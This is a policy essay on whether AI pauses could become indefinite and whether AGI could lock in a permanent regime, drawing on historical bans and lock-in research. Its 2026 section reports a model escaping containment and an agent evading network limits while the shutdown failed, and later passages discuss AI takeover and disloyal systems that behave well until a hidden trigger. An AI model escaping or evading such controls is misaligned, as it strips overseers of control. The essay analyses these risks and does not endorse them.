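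Bostrom adds that the launch of superintelligence could be delayed repeatedly even if everyone acts in good faith, because people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Someone who has decided to swim may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, and a steady discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain this. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may similarly think "not today", set a new date, and postpone again when that date comes.

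He suggests that a similar pattern could arise among perfectly consistent people. If the decision always belongs to people who are neither very old nor very sick, each group may reasonably prefer to wait, and another group will have replaced it by the time its chosen date arrives. The formula for the best launch date for people alive today gives a rough estimate of this effect. If launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people with nine expected years left should launch once the risk is down to about 51 per cent, while those with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13 per cent. Leaving the decision to the second group adds about 13 years to the wait.

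The wait would be long but finite, because each new group would launch at the same 13 per cent. It would continue indefinitely only if safety research stalled before reaching that level or the people in charge kept changing their minds. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A strictly enforced global ban would remove that competition.

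### What breaks restrictions

The largest pressure against a long AI ban is how much a country could gain by ignoring it. Barnett compares this with tax havens. Most governments would like to get rid of tax havens, but a few countries profit from low taxes, and repeated international efforts have failed to stop those countries. He thinks the only country to develop AI might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

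The cost of breaking a ban also falls over time. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a restriction that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in seven to ten years if the trend continued. It may well not continue, because a ban on making advanced chips would also slow the research that brings prices down. Better algorithms are harder to stop, since small teams can find them. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. He concludes that only a worldwide police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

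One commenter on Barnett's essay drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that if a long pause needs a police state, states will prefer to end the pause, so advocating a pause hardly raises the risk of tyranny. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies and that governments have grown greatly over two centuries. His reply shows that oppressive government is common, but not that states would accept it to hold back a technology that could make them rich.

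The historical bans that lasted put little of this pressure on anyone. Nuclear states that stopped testing in the atmosphere could test underground, Germany could replace nuclear power with coal and imported electricity, and no industry depends on cloned people. Demand for alcohol was much stronger, and the United States repealed Prohibition in less than 14 years even though the ban was in the Constitution, where repeal is very difficult. Demand for advanced AI would probably be more like demand for alcohol than for cloning, at least once people had seen what AI could do for them.

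### Barnett's forecast of an indefinite pause

In 2023 Barnett put the chance of a long, open-ended restriction on AI at 10 to 50 per cent. His estimate covers legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, even if they eventually end. He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per subjective hour.

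No country had imposed such a restriction by early December 2026. This hardly counts against the forecast, which has no deadline, and nobody could confirm it until at least a decade after AI of this kind would otherwise have spread. Barnett also expected calls for regulation to grow stronger as AI improved, and they have. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that it may be better to start with domestic rules and then extend them to other countries.

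OpenAI has also accepted independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that these limits would change as confidence in safety methods grew, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

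A restriction with a firm end date of 2040 would not meet Barnett's definition, even if it seemed long. An adjustable limit with no end date could meet it, if the people setting the limit never became confident enough to raise it. Events since 2023 make some legal restriction on AI more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that a ten-year, open-ended restriction is coming.

### Measuring what restrictions have cost

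Economists measure the cost of a restriction by estimating what would have happened without it. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha did this in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a 2019 working paper. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants and used it to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors closed after 2011 had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity had in fact replaced most of the lost output. The economists estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this came from air pollution, which killed an estimated 1,100 extra people annually.

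The phase-out also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident and the amount of waste to store, but Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below the cost. The size of that cost is less certain, since the version they published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year and the result depends heavily on the money value they assign to a death. If the closures encouraged investment in wind and solar power, as supporters of the policy argue, the true cost was lower.

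In *Implications of energy and CO₂ emission changes in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima accident*, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) calculated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power. This compares the phase-out with a better policy rather than with the one Germany would probably have followed, so the figure reflects a missed opportunity as much as the harm from a ban.

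Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because approval of the rice was delayed. They added up the disease that the rice could have prevented in each year that farmers could not grow it.

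The weak point of the estimate is its starting date. The first version of the rice, announced in 2000, had too little beta-carotene to do much good. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005, and breeders then struggled for years to get good yields from it. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice growing in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that these problems had delayed the crop more than protesters or regulators had. If the rice could not have reached Indian farmers before 2012, the estimated loss to 2014 would fall by about five-sixths.

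Restricting golden rice prevented little harm. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States have found the rice safe to eat, although critics worry that its genes might spread to other rice. The Philippines approved planting in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Vitamin A capsules already prevent some of the same deaths, so the rice would have been most valuable where capsules don't reach.

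Drug approval offers the best evidence on both the benefits and the costs of restriction, because some approved drugs turn out to be dangerous. In the early 1960s the FDA held back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States. A 1962 law then required companies to show that new drugs work. Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number of new drugs fell in other countries too, so the law can't explain all of the decline.

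*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) measures the effect of delays in drug approval. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approval became faster. The paper estimates that earlier access to medicines saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It also estimates that faster review led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, by attributing to it all the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

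Faster review seems to have caused harm that this method only partly captures. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a review deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as those approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the harm came from rushing to meet a date rather than from shorter review in general. That would also be relevant to AI restrictions that end on a fixed day.

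The benefit of the 1963 test ban is easier to see. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked that year at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5 per cent of what people receive from natural sources, and has since fallen to a small fraction of that peak. Nobody can check the benefit of restricting gain-of-function research in the same way, because the harm avoided would be a pandemic that might never have occurred.

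These estimates give little guide to the size of the loss from restricting AI. Economists know what reactors and medicines do, yet they still disagree by a factor of two or more about the loss from restricting them. Whether superintelligence would bring the benefit at all is uncertain. Anyone estimating the loss from restricting AI still needs to ask when the technology would actually have been ready and what people would have used instead, since those two questions account for most of the disagreement over Germany and Golden Rice.

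### Whether a bad outcome persists after its cause has gone

Even a restriction that ends on time can change which technologies become widely used. Economists have debated since the 1980s how often such accidents lead the world to adopt a worse technology than it could have had.

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) set out the standard model of lock-in. Two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer the first and half the second. If that preference is worth ten units to each buyer, and each earlier adopter adds one unit to a technology's value, then a technology that gets more than ten adopters ahead attracts even the buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival.

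If the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, the lead goes up and down like the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. It reaches ten after about 100 buyers on average, and from then on everybody chooses the leader. The winner depends on luck. The loser might have been better for everyone if it had been adopted as widely, but no single buyer has a reason to switch.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the famous example of lock-in. He argued that typists use QWERTY because it was established first, although the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster. According to a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, faster typing would repay the cost of retraining a typist within days.

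Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. The Navy's comparison of its two groups of typists was flawed, and August Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, may have been involved in the experiment. A more careful government test in 1956 found that typists needed about a month of retraining on the Dvorak keyboard just to regain their old speed, and that further practice on QWERTY worked at least as well as retraining.

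Liebowitz and Margolis later separated three situations that people call path dependence. In the mildest, an early choice persists and does no harm, such as which side of the road a country drives on. In the second, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better. A worthwhile change is available only in the third, where people stay with an inferior option anyway. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this is rare, because if switching would make people better off, somebody can usually profit by helping them do it, for instance by giving the better product away at first.

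Liebowitz and Margolis are right about the keyboard, and their criticism leaves Arthur's model with less evidence than its fame suggests. Their argument is weaker for laws. A company can lure customers away from a bad standard, but it has to persuade a legislature to lift a legal ban. Freitas-Groff concludes that many of the policies in his sample remain in force for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. This is close to the kind of persistence that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare in markets.

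Governments can also start the process. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Robin Cowan (1990) traced the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which chose them for submarines and gave them an early lead over designs that may have suited power stations better. A restriction that allowed some approaches to AI and forbade others could have a similar effect, which would perhaps be good if the allowed approaches were safer. The effect would last only if those approaches gained a large enough lead during the restriction that developers kept choosing them after it ended.

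### Company pauses in 2026

The first real pauses at the frontier of AI, by OpenAI and Anthropic, have both been very short. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's next pause began the following month. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and sent requests to an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

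OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. Before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and make further attempts to break its own defences, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that those attempts found weaknesses in nearly every service that still connected the models to the outside. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

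Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, this pause ended quickly because it had a specific task, and it left a lasting rule. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. The rule could easily outlast the pause by years, and it might be right to keep it.

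On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will continue if the company is not satisfied by January. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

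Nobody outside Anthropic can check this properly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that only the company knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The author still believes some delay happened, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would be a legal risk.

Six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because other research continues. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is a delay of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a three-day delay in its arrival would result in at most about 510,000 preventable deaths, compared with more than 7 million for a full six weeks.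 Safety researchers would also gain only those few days before dangerous capabilities arrive.

A rule that applies to every new model can have more effect than a single pause. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Each delay is longer than one waiting period because the waits accumulate, but it is still a few months at most because researchers carry on with the previous model. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they add little independent support because they come from the same model.

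Competition limits what any company will do alone. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay might be easier to sustain if all of them slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy, so each month of American delay should shorten the US lead by less than a month.

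## Testing whether any institution could last indefinitely

Somebody could always repeal, amend or ignore the restrictions in the historical record. A control regime would be an existential risk only if nobody could do this to it for thousands or millions of years. Some philosophers doubt that anything people do now can have predictable effects over such long periods. If they are right, nobody needs to worry much about regime lock-in, or about the permanent dictatorship that fast deployment might bring.

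### The wash-out objection

According to this objection, most effects of present choices fade over time, and those that last seem about as likely to do harm as good.

There is good evidence that the effects of past events fade. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites research on the parts of Japan and Vietnam that American aircraft bombed most heavily. Half a century later, these areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed ones in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects seem to have lasted for centuries, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but researchers have found few such cases and dispute many of them.

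It is also hard to say whether a lasting effect was good. The Roman destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and even now nobody can say with confidence whether it was for the better. Thorstad gives a formula for how far to trust a forecast of long-run value. If someone starts with an estimate of zero and a forecast then puts the value at s, the best new estimate is

D × s, where D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²)

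Here σ_U² is the variance of the values that seemed possible beforehand, and σ_ε² is the variance of the forecast's errors. If σ_ε² is nine times σ_U², the best estimate is a tenth of the forecast. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) uses a similar model in which the errors grow as forecasts reach further into the future. If they grow fast enough, near-term effects determine which action is best.

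Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, calculates that an effect with a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each century has a 1 in 2^10,000,000 chance of lasting a billion years. He then supposes, much more generously, that humanity locks in good values and afterwards has only a 1 per cent chance of losing them every million years. Under that assumption, the chance of still having them after a billion years is 0.004 per cent.

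That second calculation gives reason to worry about bad regimes. At a 1 per cent risk of ending per million years, a tyranny would last 100 million years on average, whereas our species has existed for only about 300,000 years.

Schwitzgebel also shows how easy it is to argue that almost anything benefits the distant future. Suppose a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightened the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. He thinks nobody has a good way to evaluate such arguments, including the argument that people today could lock in good values.

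### What would count as an answer

In his essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill sets three conditions that an effect must meet to escape the objection:

- It could easily have turned out otherwise.
- It lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It changes the expected value of the future in a predictable way.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, look for lasting effects in "persistent states", conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, and many people who accept the wash-out objection treat it as the only exception.

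MacAskill replies that extinction differs less from other outcomes than it seems to, because another civilisation would probably replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the time Earth has left. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. On those figures, this region would stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AIs, so anyone who calls a takeover a long-term disaster is already comparing the value of two civilisations and can't dismiss comparisons between human regimes as hopeless. This argument answers people who doubt long-term predictions but make an exception for extinction. It doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, who doubts that anyone can predict the billion-year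 effects of extinction either.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, covers the first two conditions. MacAskill adopts its definition of lock-in, which requires notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future before a given time and far fewer likely outcomes after it. The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and will very probably never adopt any others. Ord had defined lock-in as the point when key features of civilisation become almost impossible to change. That definition is hard to apply to an AI that could make a change but was built not to want it. A weakness of the newer definition is that it doesn't distinguish a hasty decree from a conclusion that a society reached after centuries of debate.

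A lock-in of this kind would answer part of the wash-out objection. Long-range forecasts are poor because the number of possible outcomes grows with time. If a lock-in made most of those outcomes very unlikely, a forecast for a million years later could be nearly as good as one for a thousand years later.

### How AGI could keep an institution going

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but they don't assume superintelligence. They argue that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of goals, pursue those goals competently, and stop anyone or anything from interfering.

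Institutions already preserve their goals in writing, but texts leave some questions unanswered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that had spent years discussing its founders' intentions with them, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

Digital copies can also be extremely accurate. Suppose an institution stores a million gigabytes of data, keeps five copies of every bit, and once a day resets all five to whatever the majority say. At the error rate of ordinary computer memory, the chance that even one bit will be wrong after a billion years is roughly 1 in 10,000. To guard against earthquakes and accidents, the institution could keep the whole set at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and staff or machines replace it within a day, the chance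 that all five ever fail together in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, which would not be true in a worldwide war or a deliberate attack.

The next step is to act on the goals. MacAskill describes how a dominant state could do this with a constitution. The state would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI authority over the AI systems and robots that serve as police and army, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution.

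The last step is to prevent disruption. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and a civilisation of machines would be much tougher than ours. It would be immune to biological disease and could run on nuclear power through years without sunlight.

Human opponents would be harder to deal with, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching all 8.3 billion people around the clock would cost more than $700 trillion a year, about six times what the world produces. Estimates of how much cheaper computing gets each decade range from 6-fold to 300-fold, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost anywhere from $120 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year. Finnveden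 and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

### What brought down earlier regimes

The most natural reason to think future regimes will fall or change is that all past ones have. *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether each of the main causes of these past changes would still operate with AGI.

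**Death of rulers.** When a ruler dies, the successor may have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AGI could remove this source of change by helping to end ageing, or by ruling directly, since software doesn't age. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing.

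Foreign attack ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilise a country without invading it. Japan had almost stopped using guns by the time an American fleet arrived in 1853, and then hurried to rearm. AGI doesn't by itself remove the threat from outsiders, which ends only if one power comes to dominate the world, states combine under one government, or attack becomes very difficult.

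**Rebellion.** A coup succeeds when soldiers or police join it or stand aside. Loyal AI systems would do neither, and a regime that used them for all its essential work would no longer need human cooperation. A popular revolt without the army's help would be overwhelmingly outmatched.

**New technology** has upset past societies. Farming brought large settlements and, with them, more acceptance of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. New inventions would stop upsetting societies once people had discovered nearly everything worth discovering, a condition called technological maturity. Well before then, a dominant enough power might have such a large lead that no invention could let a weak group overtake it.

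Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that most governments today don't want to freeze society, because voters expect them to improve it. He thinks this may change as possible improvements run out. That is speculative, but he is right that technology could weaken the wish for improvement, which is a source of change, without anyone trying to suppress it.

### Further ways to make values last

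MacAskill adds several mechanisms that would work even without an AI-enforced constitution. One is immortality. He imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and putting the copies in every post in the party leadership, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsiders interfered.

Designing new minds could also help an institution last indefinitely. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what they value. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's values too. A dictator who designed his subjects wouldn't have to spy on them, because they would sincerely support him. Design could also stop values from changing in a free society. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress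 works the same way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it may end that progress without meaning to.

People might also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could choose to be permanently certain of their religion, or a party member might choose to be incapable of disloyalty. MacAskill fears that social pressure would push ordinary people into similar choices, for instance to prove they could never adopt a view their community finds abhorrent.

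Finally, defence might become much easier than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders the advantage, until attackers found ways to overcome them. Star systems might be so hard to conquer that whoever settled them first could keep them for as long as they liked. The initial division of space would then have lasting effects, even though no single ruler would control everything.

States could also bind themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that AI could enforce an agreement forever, even if both sides later regretted it. Ordinary treaties last only while the parties keep obeying them, and states often leave. Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals.

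Some readers think self-modification would have the opposite effect to the one MacAskill describes. A commenter on his forum summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, compares self-modification and the design of new minds to faster evolution, and expects groups that fix their values to lose to groups that can still change. Another reader doubts that a culture spread over many star systems could hold together when messages take years to arrive. *AGI and Lock-in* answers this second objection fairly well by suggesting that every expedition could carry the same stored goals and an agreed procedure for settling differences. The first objection is stronger, but it applies only where groups still compete.

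### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all these tools from the beginning. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers use a short period of secure power to obtain a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40.

A regime's chance of lasting indefinitely depends on how long each stage lasts and how the risk of falling changes between stages. Suppose the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, 10,000 years takes ten stages, and the regime has a 35 per cent chance of surviving them. A billion years takes 27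 stages, and the chance is about 6 per cent. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, the regime must also reduce the risk from one stage to the next. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81 per cent.

Rulers may therefore make permanent lock-in unavoidable long before anyone invents a perfectly loyal AI, and they may do so unintentionally. AGI could cause decades' worth of upheaval in a year, and leaders who only wanted to survive it might build surveillance systems and central enforcement to prevent wars or engineered plagues. Once these were in place, making them last much longer might take few additional resources.

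A temporary halt to AI development could similarly lead to further extensions, and MacAskill (2025) hopes in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that it would. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.) The leading country might pause frontier AI for a month, then for another month, and later for several more, making each decision with better information than the last. He also imagines a world convention that drafts a one-year constitution and then renegotiates it.

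One commenter replies that the two processes are less alike than MacAskill suggests. A ruler's wish to stay in power remains constant, while people who are deliberating may change their minds, so it is unclear why each extension should lead to a longer one. The commenter also notes that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, looks rather like a gradual slide into lock-in. Both points seem right. Whether a repeatedly extended pause leads to wisdom or entrenchment depends largely on whether the people who decide on the extensions gain from them.

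### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance here measures how uncertain people should be about how good the future will be. Suppose the future's value is scored out of 100, with a current standard deviation of 30 points. A one-third fall in variance would reduce the standard deviation to about 24 points and would mean that this century's events typically move the expected score up or down by about 17.

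MacAskill's estimate is consistent with a one-in-three chance that the century completely settles the future's value, for good or ill. It is equally consistent with the century being certain to settle some important features while leaving others open. It is therefore not the same as a one-in-three chance of permanent tyranny. MacAskill gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement that the wash-out objection is wrong by a wide margin.

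His third condition is the hardest to meet, because an effect can last forever without anyone being able to predict whether it will be good. He argues, reasonably, that someone who seizes absolute power over the world is more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and would never have to listen to opposing views. It is much harder to predict how the choice between two competing democracies, or between two designs for a world constitution, would affect life in a million years.

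### Whether the AI would stay loyal

The argument depends on AI that reliably does what its owners intend, and nobody yet knows how to build it. Finnveden and colleagues accept this but think a dominant institution would find the problem easier. It could rely on human-level systems, tolerate small errors in the AI's values, and use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban less careful competitors. If the problem proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI to take over rather than ordinary human politics to continue. Someone pessimistic about alignment should therefore put less weight on an AI-enforced tyranny and more on launch risk.

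Even an AI that starts out loyal may change as it learns. Perfect storage protects its original goals, but the AI still has to apply them to a changing world. If its values are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experiences could alter them. The meaning of a concept can also shift. For example, an AI told to protect democracy would have to decide what counts as a voter if people could copy their minds.

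*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and compare their answers. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more.

Comparing copies would catch random drift but not a flaw in the original, which all the copies would share. Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution might then rely on tools that read the system's thoughts, if they worked well enough.

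An institution still worried about change could forbid its AIs to think about philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether. This is the most convincing part of the case that lock-in is feasible, because a society that never faces new questions has little reason to change its answers. But it would be a terrible sacrifice, and few founders would choose it, except perhaps those who cared only about staying in power.

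### Rivals, quarrels and decay

Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most causes of change but is less sure it could end competition between societies, because AI-run states could still attack one another. That competition might end if the first country to develop AGI gained an unbeatable lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up space, or if attacking became too costly.

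If competition never ends, the future could still be predictable in an unpleasant way. Karnofsky gives the example of a galaxy full of hard-working, aggressive beings that do little except compete for resources. This would meet the definition of lock-in even though no institution had locked it in.

Rulers may also quarrel. Finnveden and colleagues regard agreement between different groups as a much larger obstacle than the cost of the machinery. AI might help by neutrally enforcing a compromise between former opponents, but they would still have to agree on one. Copying one ruler wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Distrust could also divide them. Stalin trusted almost nobody, so copies of him might not have stayed united for long.

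In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality produces stability. He observes that cities, firms and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. He is also sceptical that any single power will suddenly pull far ahead through AI. Even if one did, he expects it to meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That may well be true, but it would do little to help people living under the regime before then.

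Hanson also argues that large systems decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that programmers patch software until it becomes too tangled to change, and then usually have to replace it. Legal codes grow more complicated in the same way, and empires rise and fall. He later cited a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a state's risk of collapse rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Firms support his argument less well, because old ones grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate than young ones.

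Hanson's examples come from organisations that had to keep adapting. A regime with rivals has to adapt too, so its AIs must keep learning and its rules will grow more tangled. A regime without rivals could stop changing and avoid most of this decay. The examples therefore give much less reason to expect a single power ruling the world to fall.

Hanson is most persuasive about MacAskill's remedies. MacAskill's book proposes limiting competition between countries and cultures so that humanity has time to reflect before its values become fixed. Hanson answers that any central power strong enough to impose those limits would itself be likely to fix values, a risk he says MacAskill doesn't consider. The same concern applies to any institution strong enough to restrict AI worldwide.

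### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that lock-in is feasible. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. They are much more cautious about whether anyone would build such an institution, and acknowledge that almost nobody may want one whose goals they could never revise.

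Some people will probably try to make an institution permanent. Many rulers have purged their opponents to make their ideas last. People with better motives may want permanent protection for human rights, or a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Karnofsky adds that a society that stays open must keep choosing openness, while one that chooses lock-in may need to do so only once. If the chance of choosing lock-in were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. But the yearly chance could fall if an open society built up defences against lock-in, just as a tyrant could build them up against revolt.

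Schwitzgebel doubts that people today could bind their descendants if those descendants are as creative and intelligent as philosophers hope. He also suspects that a rigid system would break when something unexpected happened. Both are good reasons to doubt that a free society would lock itself in by accident, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that a ruler who would be content with less creative descendants could lock a society in.

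The arguments that an institution could last indefinitely are fairly strong, provided that someone can build reliably loyal AGI and no serious rival remains, but estimates of how likely this is to happen are mostly informed guesses. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that such an institution is possible, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anybody would build one if it were, should put the risk of lock-in at 8 per cent. If half of such institutions would be bad, the risk of a bad lock-in is 4 per cent. A restriction on AI could raise or lower that figure, depending mainly on whether the people enforcing it have AGI themselves.

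## Judging which AI restrictions could lead to permanent control

A restriction on AI could lead to permanent control through either a ban on building AGI or a monopoly in which only one authorised body may build it. Enforcing a ban may take more and more surveillance, until the enforcers run a world police state or humanity gives up advanced AI for good. A monopoly is usually more dangerous, because it gives the people in charge the strongest known means of staying in power.

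### What a prohibition withholds from its enforcers

An institution that wanted to last forever would use AGI to police, to fight and to keep its goals from changing. A ban on AGI that applies to everyone also applies to its enforcers, so they have to rely on human inspectors, soldiers and judges, who can refuse orders or take bribes, and who eventually retire.

Caplan's account of why totalitarian states fall suggests that this is a serious handicap. Writing for the economics site Econlib (2005), he argues that a regime survives only if its next leaders believe in it. But while free countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, which weakens their belief, or fall behind. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government,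 which would leave no free countries to learn from.

A strict worldwide ban on advanced AI increases the political danger but withholds the technology most likely to solve a regime's succession problem. A monopoly on AGI could bring both the political danger and that technology. As one Econlib reader pointed out to Caplan, a world government would have no foreign enemies to justify emergency powers, but one founded to prevent human extinction would always have that threat to cite instead.

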